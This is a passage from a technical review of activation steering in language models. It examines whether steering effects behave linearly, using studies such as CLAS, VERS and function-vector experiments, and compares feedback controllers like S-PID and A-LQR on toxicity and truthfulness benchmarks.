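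*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the largest dataset, with 1.4 million steered answers from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. It covers 150 concepts, 50 prompts and up to 45 steering strengths per method. A language model judged whether each answer was understeered (the concept was missing), successful or oversteered (the answer was incoherent). As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

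This pattern looks like strong evidence against linear dynamics, but two linear scores can produce it. Suppose an answer succeeds only if its concept score and its coherence score are both above zero, and each unit of strength α raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1:

| Prompt | Concept score | Coherence score | Strengths that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α − 2 | 5 − α | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | α − 4 | 7 − α | 4 to 7 |
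| 3 | α − 6 | 5 − α | None |

The three prompts differ only in where they start, and the effect of steering is proportional to α and equal in all three. Yet the share of successes rises from one third at α = 3 to two thirds at α = 4.5 and falls back to one third at α = 6, and the third prompt fails at every strength.

A reversal at intermediate strengths is harder to reconcile with equal and proportional effects. In the 35-billion-parameter model, moderate pushes towards using tools made performance worse, while strong ones led to a new, stable behaviour. The effect in the two-variable system at x₁ = −1 also started in the wrong direction and reversed at higher strengths. The tool-use result comes from one of five traits in a single model, and it concerns an agent's behaviour, which can have several thresholds of its own.

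### What the first few tokens reveal

Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome from the start of an answer. They let the steered model write up to six tokens and ran the unsteered model on the same text. Because the tokens were identical, any difference between the activations came from the vector. They measured these differences at several layers and at the first, second, fourth and sixth tokens. They then used the measurements to train a classifier, based on decision trees, to predict the three outcomes.

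On 30 concepts absent from the training data, the classifier had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three outcomes) of about 0.72 for difference-of-means vectors. Giving every answer the same label would score at most 0.33. The classifier was best at recognising oversteering, identifying about 90% of cases, but it often misclassified successes as understeering. Part of its accuracy probably comes from having the steering strength as an input, since strong steering often breaks the text.

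The first two of the four token positions accounted for more than 75% of the classifier's total input importance, compared with 50% if all four had been equally important. The direction of the activation change mattered more than its size. By using the classifier to rank steering strengths, the researchers found a successful strength for about 98% of the prompt–concept pairs that had one, while generating about 11% as many tokens as an exhaustive search.

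These measurements could directly test a linear model's prediction that, for a fixed concept, strength and layer, steering produces the same change in activations for every prompt. The classifier's success doesn't settle this, because its inputs also differ between concepts, and linear dynamics allow each concept's vector to have its own effect. The test requires comparing the changes across the 50 prompts for each concept separately.

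### Does each input have its own geometry?

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* proposes that inputs differ in their sensitivity to steering because each activation mixes many overlapping concepts. For each input, the paper defines an axis from the prompt's original activation to its activation when an instruction to express the concept is added. Under the hypothesis, the part of a steering vector along this axis moves the text towards the concept, and the direction of the perpendicular part determines whether the concept appears early, late or not at all.

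The paper calls the favourable perpendicular directions sensitive sectors, and proves that one can't reliably infer them from the axis. When a space has more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis but have different sensitive sectors.

In experiments with 100 concepts and two models, shrinking the perpendicular part made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths but kept the text coherent for longer. The paper also found that pairs of inputs with similar axes did not need similar strengths (correlation −0.034), and takes this as evidence that the sensitive sectors are specific to each input.

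That conclusion doesn't follow from the second result, because the similarity measure ignores length. If one input needs a shift of (1, 0) and another needs a shift of (3, 0), the two shifts count as perfectly similar, but the second input needs three times the steering strength, even if both inputs respond identically to any given steering vector.

The maps of sensitive sectors have a similar weakness. Any linear score rises with pushes in one half of a plane and falls with pushes in the other, so a single input would have favourable and unfavourable sectors even if the score were linear. Evidence against linearity would require sectors that differ between inputs in the same coordinates, but the paper computes separate coordinates for each input.

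The best evidence that the model's response to a push depends on its state therefore comes from the multiple-choice experiments and from Skifstad and colleagues' finding that Jacobians differ between prompts. Most of the other results concern which concepts are steerable, or use judgements of text that could vary even if every push had the same effect. The multiple-choice experiments measure only the next token, so they are evidence about layers, not generation steps.

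### Keeping the direction and varying the strength

Defenders of linear steering can reply that the direction is right and only the strength needs to change. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, test this with a method called CLAS, which replaces the activation h with

h + (c · h + b) d

The steering direction d is fixed for each layer. The expression in brackets is the strength, a linear function of the current activation, so it can differ for every token and be negative. The researchers obtained d from up to 200 labelled prompts and learned c and b from only ten examples of desired answers.

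They compared CLAS with a fixed strength on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and positive sentiment. The last column gives the share of the distance to 100% accuracy that CLAS recovered:

| Model | Accuracy, fixed strength | Accuracy, CLAS | Distance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 86.5% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 88.0% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 83.6% | 37% |
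| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 58.9% | 16% |

A small model will get some arithmetic wrong however well one steers it, so full accuracy isn't a realistic goal for every model. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 42% to 76% on arithmetic but only from 86% to 87.5% on sentiment, and it fell from 82% to 77% when the goal was pompous vocabulary. A fixed steering strength seems enough for some simple changes of tone and style.

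Adapting to context explains only part of CLAS's improvement over a fixed steering strength. CLAS also learns a separate strength rule for each layer and trains on the desired answers, whereas the fixed-strength method uses one strength for all layers. Another adaptive method, which scales the steering strength with a probe's output, did about as well as a fixed strength.

CLAS reached average accuracies of 47% to 72% even with random directions, compared with 23% to 36% when their strength was fixed. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with CLAS outperformed the proper direction with a fixed strength. The learned strengths evidently account for much of CLAS's accuracy, so the results are weaker evidence for the concept directions than they first appear. The proper directions still gave the best results on average in all four models.

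Steering with a variable strength can also succeed when the response depends on the state. In the two-variable system, adding 0.5 to x₁ raises the next x₂ at x₁ = 1 but lowers it at x₁ = −1. CLAS can instead add 0.5x₁, which uses the same steering direction but changes the sign of the push between the two states. The next x₂ then rises by 1.25x₁², which is 1.25 in both cases.

One could therefore check the signs of the steering strengths that CLAS learns for a single goal. If the strengths stay positive and vary only in size, the inputs may start at different distances from the target. If they change sign between inputs, and reversing the signs makes steering fail, CLAS is compensating for a response that depends on the state.

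## What happens to a steering edit after it is made?

The multiple-choice experiments measured an edit's effect only at the next token. A linear model also predicts how the added vector changes as it passes through later layers, and by what factor its effect grows or fades at each later generation step. Several recent experiments tested parts of these predictions.

### Up through the layers

Most steering vectors come from example texts. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) instead trained theirs by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Each training run added one vector to every token's activations at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at almost any layer achieved a large part of the improvement from retraining the whole model. Perhaps a vector added low in the network turns into the higher layers' vectors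 as it moves up.

To check this, they ran the model on the same texts with and without a vector and subtracted the activations at every layer above the edit. They compared the resulting shifts by cosine similarity:

| Comparison | Result in Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Each token's shift with the vector trained at that layer | Drops quickly to nearly zero |
| Each token's shift with the average shift over all tokens | At least 0.8 one layer up, then lower but always above 0.3, rising again in late layers |

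The first result rules out the simple explanation, but the edit could still propagate linearly, because a matrix can turn a vector in any direction. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

The second comparison is a better test. If every layer multiplied the shift by a fixed matrix, all tokens would have the same shift and the similarity would be 1 at every layer. Attention with fixed weights would not change this, because a weighted average of identical shifts is the same shift.

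If all the shifts have length 1, the length of their average equals the average similarity c. This average is the best prediction that ignores context, and it accounts for a share c² of the shifts' squared length, which is 64% for c = 0.8 and 9% for c = 0.3. A fixed matrix could therefore predict most of a shift one layer above the edit, but much less of it in the layers where contexts differ most.

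Vectors added at different layers had similar effects by the final layer. Their average shifts there had pairwise similarities of at least 0.75, except for the vector added at the last layer, which had a similarity of about 0.21 to the others. Repeated multiplication by matrices could produce this convergence, since it favours the directions that the matrices stretch most. However, the researchers trained all the vectors for the same task, so we would expect similar final shifts in a nonlinear network too.

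### Adding a vector and subtracting it later

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a model still needs the added vector once the next few layers have processed it. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They added the vector at the last token of a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers. They then subtracted the same vector at a higher layer, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had written in response.

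Subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect in all fourteen cases, seven in Qwen2.5-7B and seven in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction was at layers 22–24 of Qwen's 28 or layers 18–25 of Llama's 32. Shih and colleagues conclude that the model does not quickly convert the vector into a self-sustaining task representation.

In a linear model, let P be the product of the matrices between the addition and the subtraction, and R the product of the matrices above. The subtraction leaves a change in the readout of

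w · R(P − I)v = w · RPv − w · Rv

The first term on the right is the full effect of the original edit. The second is the effect of adding v directly at the higher layer. If their difference is zero, the linear model predicts that adding v only at the higher layer works just as well as the original edit. This would happen if the residual stream carried v upwards and only late layers used it.

If the vector failed at the higher layer, the layers in between would have to produce something that works only while v is still present. A product of fixed matrices cannot reproduce such an interaction. The result is therefore compatible with linear propagation, but the real test would be to add the vector at each later layer alone.

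Shih and colleagues also compared the vectors with the activation changes that occur naturally when the examples have correct answers. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shortened to the natural length, they had almost no effect:

| Model | Effect at full length | Effect at natural length | Natural-length effect if proportional |
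|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.544 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.017 | 0.032 |

An effect of 1 equals the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at all the remaining layers. Shih and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that steering does not recreate the model's natural activation at that layer. But the same collapse would be expected if the response were proportional, and both measured values agree with the last column within their error. This agreement is only weak evidence for linearity, because the error is large enough that there may be no effect.

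### How long can an edit last in the cache?

Once the model moves on to the next token, an edit can still affect it through the attention cache or through the sampled token. The effect through the cache is unlikely to decay at a fixed rate. For example, suppose an edit adds δ to the value stored for one token, and later tokens spread their attention evenly. When the text has t tokens, the edited token gets a weight of 1/t, so the attention output shifts by δ/t, which shrinks by a smaller fraction with each new token.

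This shift shrinks to 91% of its size as the text grows from 10 tokens to 11, but only to 99.9% as it grows from 1,000 to 1,001. A linear model fitted to short answers would therefore overestimate how fast the effect fades in long ones. Real attention is also selective, so an edited token may have no effect for a hundred steps and then a large one when a later token attends to it.

Averaging also limits how much repeated edits can build up within one layer. If edits add δ to a share p of the tokens and attention is spread evenly, the output shifts by pδ, however long the text is. The shift reaches the full δ only if every token is edited, and editing one token in fifty gives 2% of it.

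### Steering at paragraph breaks

Reasoning models often check their work in paragraphs that begin with "Wait" or "Hmm". *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reduces this checking by adding a single vector at paragraph breaks. The vector comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description.

Vitenko took 35 points in one answer where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt about its own work. In each point's description, Vitenko replaced the prediction of what came next with a fixed sentence predicting that the solution would continue. This changed the activation rebuilt from the description, and the scaled average of the 35 changes is the steering vector N. During generation, VERS adds N at layer 20 of 28, scaled to the length of the current activation.

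On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, the model used 46% fewer tokens and lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. On MATH-500, which is harder, it used 31% fewer tokens and lost 3 points. Random vectors of the same length did not shorten the answers. Prompting the model for concise solutions instead saved 35% of the tokens on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy.

To see whether the effect changes over a long answer, Vitenko counted the paragraphs that started with doubt. This earlier test used 120 questions and a similar vector built from 297 answers:

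| Position of paragraph | No steering | Steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The random vector had the same length and was added at the same places, so the effect depends on the direction of N, not just on disturbing the model. Steering still works at the fiftieth paragraph.

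The percentages are too close to zero to show whether the steering effect stays constant. Suppose 42% of paragraphs start with doubt without steering, and steering lowers the log-odds by 6, which leaves 0.2%. If the effect weakened to 5, the share would be 0.5%, and if it doubled to 12, the share would be almost zero. All three would look alike in the table. But Vitenko found that repetition didn't increase and paragraph length didn't change over the course of the answers, so the effect is unlikely to grow much.

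### An effect that lasts because the method repeats it

VERS adds its vector about 36 times in a typical answer, so the table can't show how long the effect of one edit lasts. In a second experiment, Vitenko separated the effects of new edits from those of earlier ones by running the text of 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model with and without the edits.

About 1% of the tokens came right after an edited paragraph break, and the edits typically changed the probability of these tokens by a factor of 793. The edits could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For 99.1% of those tokens, the ratio of their probabilities with and without the edits was between 0.8 and 1.2, and it exceeded 10 for only 30 tokens.

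The push therefore acts strongly on one token and then almost disappears, even with dozens of earlier edits still in the cache. In the formula for repeated pushes, the factor from one paragraph to the next is near zero. The pushes do not build up noticeably, and the effect persists because VERS makes a new push at the next break.

More frequent edits may behave differently. Vitenko cites work by Kang and colleagues in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. VERS edits only about 1–5% of tokens, which would keep the build-up small if attention were spread evenly.

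Because the rerun holds the text fixed, it leaves out the edit's effect through sampled tokens, which is probably the important one here. If a paragraph begins with "Therefore" instead of "Wait", the rest of it will usually differ too, even if the edited activation has no further direct effect.

Another comparison shows that most of the saving is available by changing only the first word of a paragraph. On 400 MATH problems, VERS saved 32% of tokens. Forbidding the model to start paragraphs with common English words of doubt, from the same point in the answer onwards, saved 25%. The direction of the vector still matters. In a smaller test, a difference-of-means vector removed just as many doubting paragraphs but shortened the reasoning by only 27%, compared with 55% for VERS.

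### Reversing the vector

Linear dynamics predict that −N has the opposite effect of N, and it does, at least in sign. At a quarter of the usual strength, −N raised the number of doubting paragraphs per answer from 29 to 53, an increase of 24. The increase was 51 at half strength, about twice as large, and 195 at full strength, almost four times the increase at half strength. These counts include a feedback effect, because a longer answer has more paragraph breaks and so receives more pushes.

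Vitenko also built a vector P to increase doubt. It came from the same 35 points, but the replacement sentence in each description predicted a sentence beginning "Wait". P made answers up to 15% longer but did not measurably change the number of doubting paragraphs at any strength. P and N have a cosine similarity of 0.022, so they are almost orthogonal rather than opposite.

This asymmetry is compatible with linear dynamics. N is the change from the original description to one predicting continuation, and P is the change from the same original to one predicting doubt. These changes don't have to point in opposite directions. The model was also already about to doubt itself at all 35 points, so asking for doubt may have changed little that was relevant.

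P may fail because of where Vitenko collected the examples, which would be a problem with estimating the vector. A test with single edits fits this explanation. Before ordinary paragraphs, one edit towards doubt raised the share of paragraphs that started with doubt from 9% to 35%. Before paragraphs starting with "Wait", where the share was already 96.5%, it made no difference.

### Some checks are useful

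On competition problems, VERS reduced accuracy in every model size:

| Qwen3 model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1.7B | −7.0 |
| 8B | −3.2 |
| 30B | −5.4 |
| 235B | −5.6 |

On MATH-500, the loss grew from zero at the easiest level to 8.2 points at the hardest. This may be because harder problems need more of their checks, although Vitenko notes that the tests don't distinguish this from other side effects. For example, at full strength, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems.

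Vitenko tried to keep the useful checks in two ways. The first was to build the vector only from checks that had left a correct answer unchanged. This vector worked no better than N and was nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.98–0.99) to one built from checks that had corrected a wrong answer.

The second used a linear probe to predict when a useful check was about to start, and skipped the push at those moments. The probe distinguished them fairly well, but skipping them saved fewer tokens without preserving more accuracy than skipping at random. So the push can reliably suppress doubt, but the developer still doesn't know when to apply it. A better forecast of how the activation responds would not solve that problem by itself.

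### One push at the right word

If a word changed by steering can influence the words that follow, steering once might be enough. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this with vectors for verb tense and aspect ("is driving" versus "has driven"). Steering every generated token put at least 94% of freely written sentences into the desired tense in two models, but it often changed the topic too.

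They then varied the location of the edit by hand in a few sentences. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to repeat "It is snowing" while they steered it towards the past tense:

| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt's sentence | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The last token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
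| The generated "It", just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| The first generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| The latest token throughout generation | It was a day… |

A single edit at "It" is enough because the model then writes "was", which stays in the text. An edit one token later fails because the model has already written "is". An edit one token earlier, at the end of the prompt, also fails. Edits to the verb in the prompt succeed even though they are several tokens further back, so rapid decay over distance can't by itself explain the results. These edits probably work because the model attends to the verb tokens when it copies the sentence, but they also changed more tokens than the failed edits did. The pattern is only suggestive because it comes from a handful of sentences.

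The strength of the push also mattered. The best values were 5–25 in Llama and 100–250 in Qwen2.5-7B, and they tended to rise with depth in both models. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the length of the activation vectors, which are longer in Qwen and grow from layer to layer. A linear model that assigns the same effect to the same push at every layer would not capture this variation with depth.

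### Strong at first, then weaker

A compromise between one push and constant steering is to reduce the strength over time. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used the schedule

α(t) = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts generated tokens from zero. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strengths for the first four tokens are 400, 119, 50 and 26, so most of the steering happens at the very start.

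Xie introduced the decaying schedule because constant steering could make the model repeat a word, as in "Since Since Since". With a vector from a sparse autoencoder, the schedule raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on GSM8K from 22% to 52%, with no worked examples in the prompt. Adding the word "to" to the prompt gave almost the same accuracy, 51.6%. The vector probably works by getting the model to start a step-by-step solution, which the model then continues based on the text it has already written.

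In a linear system, a large first push followed by small ones can also hold a shift constant. If a fraction a of the shift s remains after each step, the first push should be s and every later one (1 − a)s. For a = 0.95, each later push is 5% of the first. But Xie chose the schedule by comparing accuracies, without measuring how quickly a push fades in the model. The schedule's success is therefore not evidence that a is close to 1, especially since one extra word works about as well.

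The last-layer vectors of Sinii and colleagues are an even clearer case, because an edit there can't enter the cache. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the unsteered model's prompt produced about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain.

### An edit that lasts by itself

Shih and colleagues also created a case in which a single edit persists without being repeated. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on a puzzle with eight possible states. Each move changes the state, and the model writes down the new state after every move. They edited the activation at one of these written states so that it encoded a different state, but left the printed token unchanged.

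In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. In the second version, when the model wrote the states itself, it followed the edited course in about 86% of cases at each of the next three states. In the first version, it did so less often, but still more often than chance.

A linear model can describe this puzzle exactly with eight observables, each equal to 1 in one state and 0 in the others. Every move only reorders the eight numbers, so its matrix has eigenvalues of magnitude 1, and a difference between two states neither grows nor fades. The constant 86% fits this well. But each move needs its own matrix, and the researchers had trained the language model on a task with this structure. The written states also help the edit persist, because after the first changed state the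 language model can read the new course from its own text.

### Does reasoning need different directions at different times?

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions*, argue that a fixed steering vector isn't useful throughout an answer, because one that helps a model explore ideas may interfere when the model has to verify them. Their method, STIR, stores many vectors, each the difference between activations from successful and failed attempts at the same point in a problem. During generation, it looks up vectors that suit the current activation, tries the best ones for a few tokens, and then either adds one or does nothing.

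Averaged over six benchmarks, STIR improved accuracy by 1.9 to 7.5 percentage points in four models, while SEAL, which uses one fixed vector, changed it by between −6.7 and +2.4 points. This comparison favours adaptive steering, but STIR also learns from correct answers, tests its edits in advance and can skip an intervention. Removing the advance tests lowered accuracy by 10 points on one benchmark and 7 on another, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the tests rather than from having several directions.

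These results also do not show that the directions differ by phase, because STIR might be choosing vectors by type of problem. A direct test would be to build one vector from exploration and another from verification, then try each in both phases.

VERS provides some evidence to the contrary, at least for doubt. The same direction suppressed doubt from the first paragraph to the fiftieth, and useful and redundant checks produced nearly the same vector. The developer may want different behavior in different phases, even where the model responds to steering in the same way.

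In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compute a separate edit for each token. The network builds each edit in several small steps within one layer, recomputing the direction after every step. Edits made in three steps scored 1.015, compared with 0.837 for a single step, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression, instruction following and fluency. This suggests that the best direction depends on the activation, but the steps all take place before the model generates the next token, so they provide no evidence about phases of reasoning.

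### Are there fixed rates of decay?

None of these experiments estimates how fast the effect of a single steering edit grows or decays. Vitenko's single edits come close, but the test recorded only the next 60 tokens and scored only whether the next paragraph began with doubt. The longer VERS tests repeat the edit, Xie's schedule itself sets the decay, and the puzzle experiment follows an edit for only a few states.

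The closest measurement over many tokens is still the altered-prompt experiment by Jaca and colleagues, in which the two runs moved apart in jumps at changed tokens rather than at a steady rate. The steering experiments fit this pattern. VERS has little effect through the cache, while one changed word can redirect a whole answer.

Fixed rates could still hold for averages, as in the earlier belief example. One could test for this in a language model by adding a vector once, sampling many continuations with and without it, and plotting the difference in average score at each later step. If the effect decays at a single fixed rate, the logarithm of the difference falls along a straight line. If it decays at several rates, the logarithm approaches a straight line after enough steps. Under a Koopman model, the set of rates would have to be the same in every context.

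## Do controllers built on linear models steer more reliably?

A steering vector fixed in advance stays the same even if its effect fades, overshoots or goes the wrong way. A controller computes each edit from the current activation, so it can correct unexpected errors. With a linear model of how the activation changes, it can also plan several edits ahead. An evaluation of linear models therefore has to separate the benefit of predicting the activation from the benefit of measuring it.

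### Feedback without a model

*LiSeCo* (2024) describes an early controller that makes no predictions. A linear probe scores the activation, and the controller makes the smallest edit that brings the score within chosen bounds. For a probe w and a required score s*, that edit is

u = (s* − w · h) w / (w · w)

In the earlier politeness example, w is (2, 1) and the activation (1, 3) scores 5. If the required score is 7, the edit is (0.8, 0.4), which raises the score to exactly 7. An activation that already scores 7 or more gets no edit.

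Engineers more often use PID controllers, whose correction is the sum of three terms. The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the sum of past errors, and the derivative term to the latest change in the error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies this rule from layer to layer. Skifstad and colleagues object that the method computes its corrections beforehand from example texts, which makes it effectively open-loop. Their version, S-PID, measures the error at every layer while the model runs.

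S-PID led to much less toxic text than the original PID method in one of three models. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead to offensive text, Qwen2.5-14B wrote toxic continuations 3.26% of the time without steering, 3.52% with the original PID method, and 0.60% with S-PID. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the two methods differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

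### Planning with a linear model

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the standard way to plan edits with a linear model. Let z be the deviation from a target, and suppose that

z(k+1) = A(k) z(k) + B(k) u(k)

The regulator chooses the edits u that minimise a total penalty. Each step adds zᵀQz for missing the target and uᵀRu for the size of the edit, and the last step has a separate penalty for missing the target. The matrices Q and R set the balance between accuracy and small edits.

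The solution works backwards from the last step. In one dimension with B = 1, let the cost after the next step be S times the square of the next deviation. The best edit minimises

r u² + S (a z + u)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

u = −K z, with K = a S / (r + S)

Substituting this edit back in shows that the cost from the current step onwards is again a number times z². That number is q + a² r S / (r + S), and it serves as S for the step before. With matrices, the same calculation gives

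K = (R + BᵀSB)⁻¹ BᵀSA

and the previous S is Q + AᵀS(A − BK).

In a two-step example with a, q, r and the final penalty all equal to 1, the last gain is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, S for the step before is 1.5, and the first gain is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If the deviation starts at 10, the first edit is −6, which leaves 4, and the second is −2, which leaves 2. The total penalty is 160, compared with 300 for doing nothing. The regulator stops short of the target because closing the remaining gap would add more to the penalty on edits than it would remove from the penalty on deviation.

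The first gain also depends on what the second step will do to the deviation:

| Factor a at the second step | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

The regulator corrects less at the first step if the second step will erase the deviation anyway, and more if the second step will double it. A PID controller with fixed settings would make the same first edit in both cases, so this adjustment comes from the linear model.

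The gains depend only on the matrices, so one can compute them before the language model generates any text, but the edits still respond to the measured deviation. If some effect missing from the linear model raises the deviation from 4 to 7 after the first edit, the second edit becomes −3.5 instead of the planned −2, which leaves a deviation of 3.5 rather than 5.

### From the regulator to a language model

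Skifstad and colleagues call their controller A-LQR. It works as follows:

1. At each layer, compute the difference of means between desired and undesired examples. Call its length μ and its direction v, a vector of length 1.
2. Measure the feature strength of an activation h as v · h, and set the target to λμ. The user chooses one λ for all layers.
3. Average the activations of the desired examples at each layer, and compute the layer's Jacobian at that average.
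4. Use these Jacobians as the matrices A, and calculate all the gains K once.
5. While the model generates text, add (λμ − v · h) K v to the last token's activation as it leaves the layer.

In the politeness example, the rude texts have an average feature strength of 0.8μ and the polite ones 1.8μ, so λ = 1 sets a target only slightly more polite than the rude average. The right λ depends on where the two groups' feature strengths lie relative to zero, which can differ between layers and concepts.

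K and v are both fixed in advance, so Kv is a fixed vector. At each layer, A-LQR therefore always pushes the activation along the same line, with a strength that is a linear function of the activation. CLAS, the method of Hsu and colleagues, makes an edit of the same form but learns its strengths from example answers. Because Kv is fixed, one vector per layer could replace the gain matrices, which take up about 2 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B.

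A-LQR can therefore adjust to how far an activation is from the target, but not to a layer that responds differently in different contexts. Two activations with the same feature strength get the same edit, even if the next layers change its effect in opposite directions. A-LQR would measure the resulting error at later layers, but would again correct it along a fixed direction at each layer.

Skifstad and colleagues plan from the first layer to the last for a single token, then apply the same gains again at each new token. The calculation does not predict how an edit will affect the next token.

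### The error bound

They also prove a bound on how far the activations can stray from a reference trajectory. Let d be the distance from the reference at one layer. At the next layer, the distance is at most

c d + ε + (L/2) d²

The factor c measures how strongly the controlled linear model shrinks or stretches deviations. The constant ε appears because the averages of the example activations do not exactly follow the network's dynamics. The last term bounds the error from replacing the layer with its Jacobian, and L measures how quickly the Jacobian changes.

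With c = 0.5, L = 0.1 and ε = 0, a distance of 4 shrinks to at most 2.8. For a distance of 12, the bound is 13.2, so it no longer guarantees any improvement. The guarantee ends at a distance of 10, where the quadratic term cancels the shrinkage. Strong steering, or a prompt far from the examples, can easily put an activation outside the range where the bound guarantees improvement.

Skifstad and colleagues estimated L as the largest value they observed in sampled runs, and the bound then held in ten runs of Gemma-2-2B. These runs check the theory, but they don't guarantee that the bound will hold for new prompts, because the true maximum may be higher than the largest observed value.

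The theorem also covers a different controller from the one used for steering. It assumes that the edit responds to the entire deviation from the reference, but the steering rule responds only to the component along v, so it does not correct deviations perpendicular to v.

### How much does the linear model add?

S-PID has the same target as A-LQR and also measures the error at every layer, but it has no model of later layers. Comparing the two therefore nearly isolates the benefit of the linear model. The table gives the share of toxic continuations and the perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a second language model (Mistral 7B). Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

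| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, S-PID | Toxic, A-LQR | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, S-PID | Perplexity, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 8.89 | 191.95 | 11.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 | 11.68 | 12.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 8.96 | 375.94 | 22.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.10 | 8.35 |
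| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61 | 8.86 | 8.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.65 | 6.66 | 7.89 |

In Gemma-2-2B, S-PID achieved 84% of A-LQR's reduction in toxicity. A-LQR's advantage is clearest in two of the small models, where S-PID ruined the text and A-LQR did not. This may be because A-LQR penalizes large edits, although it still more than doubled the perplexity of Qwen2.5-3B.

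Steering does not always require feedback or planning. Mean-AcT, which shifts activations by a constant vector, lowered toxicity in Gemma-2-2B to 0.50% with a perplexity of 8.70, better than S-PID on both measures. But Mean-AcT had no benefit in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where A-LQR lowered toxicity from 3.26% to 0.12%. A-LQR was more reliable in the sense that its results were more consistent across models than those of the methods without online feedback.

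These comparisons depend on the settings, because Skifstad and colleagues tuned each method for low toxicity and acceptable text quality. In a second test, they used only highly toxic prompts and varied λ. At equal values of λ up to 1.5, S-PID usually reduced toxicity more. The regulator deliberately stops short of its target, so equal λ does not mean equally strong steering. It is fairer to compare settings with similar toxicity:

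| Model | Method | λ | Toxic | Share of word pairs that are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | S-PID | 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.58 |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-LQR | 2.5 | 1.0% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | S-PID | 1 | 2.7% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | A-LQR | 2.5 | 1.3% | 0.55 |

A low share of distinct word pairs suggests repetitive text. S-PID was slightly better on both measures in Gemma-2-2B, and A-LQR was better on both in Llama-3-8B. The share of distinct pairs is a crude measure because gibberish can be very varied. When S-PID's perplexity reached 376 in Qwen2.5-3B, the share was higher than without steering.

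### More truthful answers, at a price

The second main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer. MMLU, the collection of exam questions, served as a check for side effects:

| Model | Truthfulness score, unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR | MMLU, unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR |
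|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.64 | 58.26 | 67.81 | 51.94 | 50.78 | 48.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.22 | 62.99 | 63.63 | 64.71 | 64.36 | 65.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.17 | 61.48 | 76.28 | 78.80 | 75.90 | 71.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.29 | 78.52 | 84.70 | 82.83 | 79.24 | 75.40 |

Averaged over all seven models in this test, the score rose from 46.7 to 61.7 with S-PID and to 67.8 with A-LQR. S-PID, which does not use a linear model, achieved about 70% of A-LQR's improvement. In Llama-3-8B, the linear model added less than one point, which is within the reported variation between runs.

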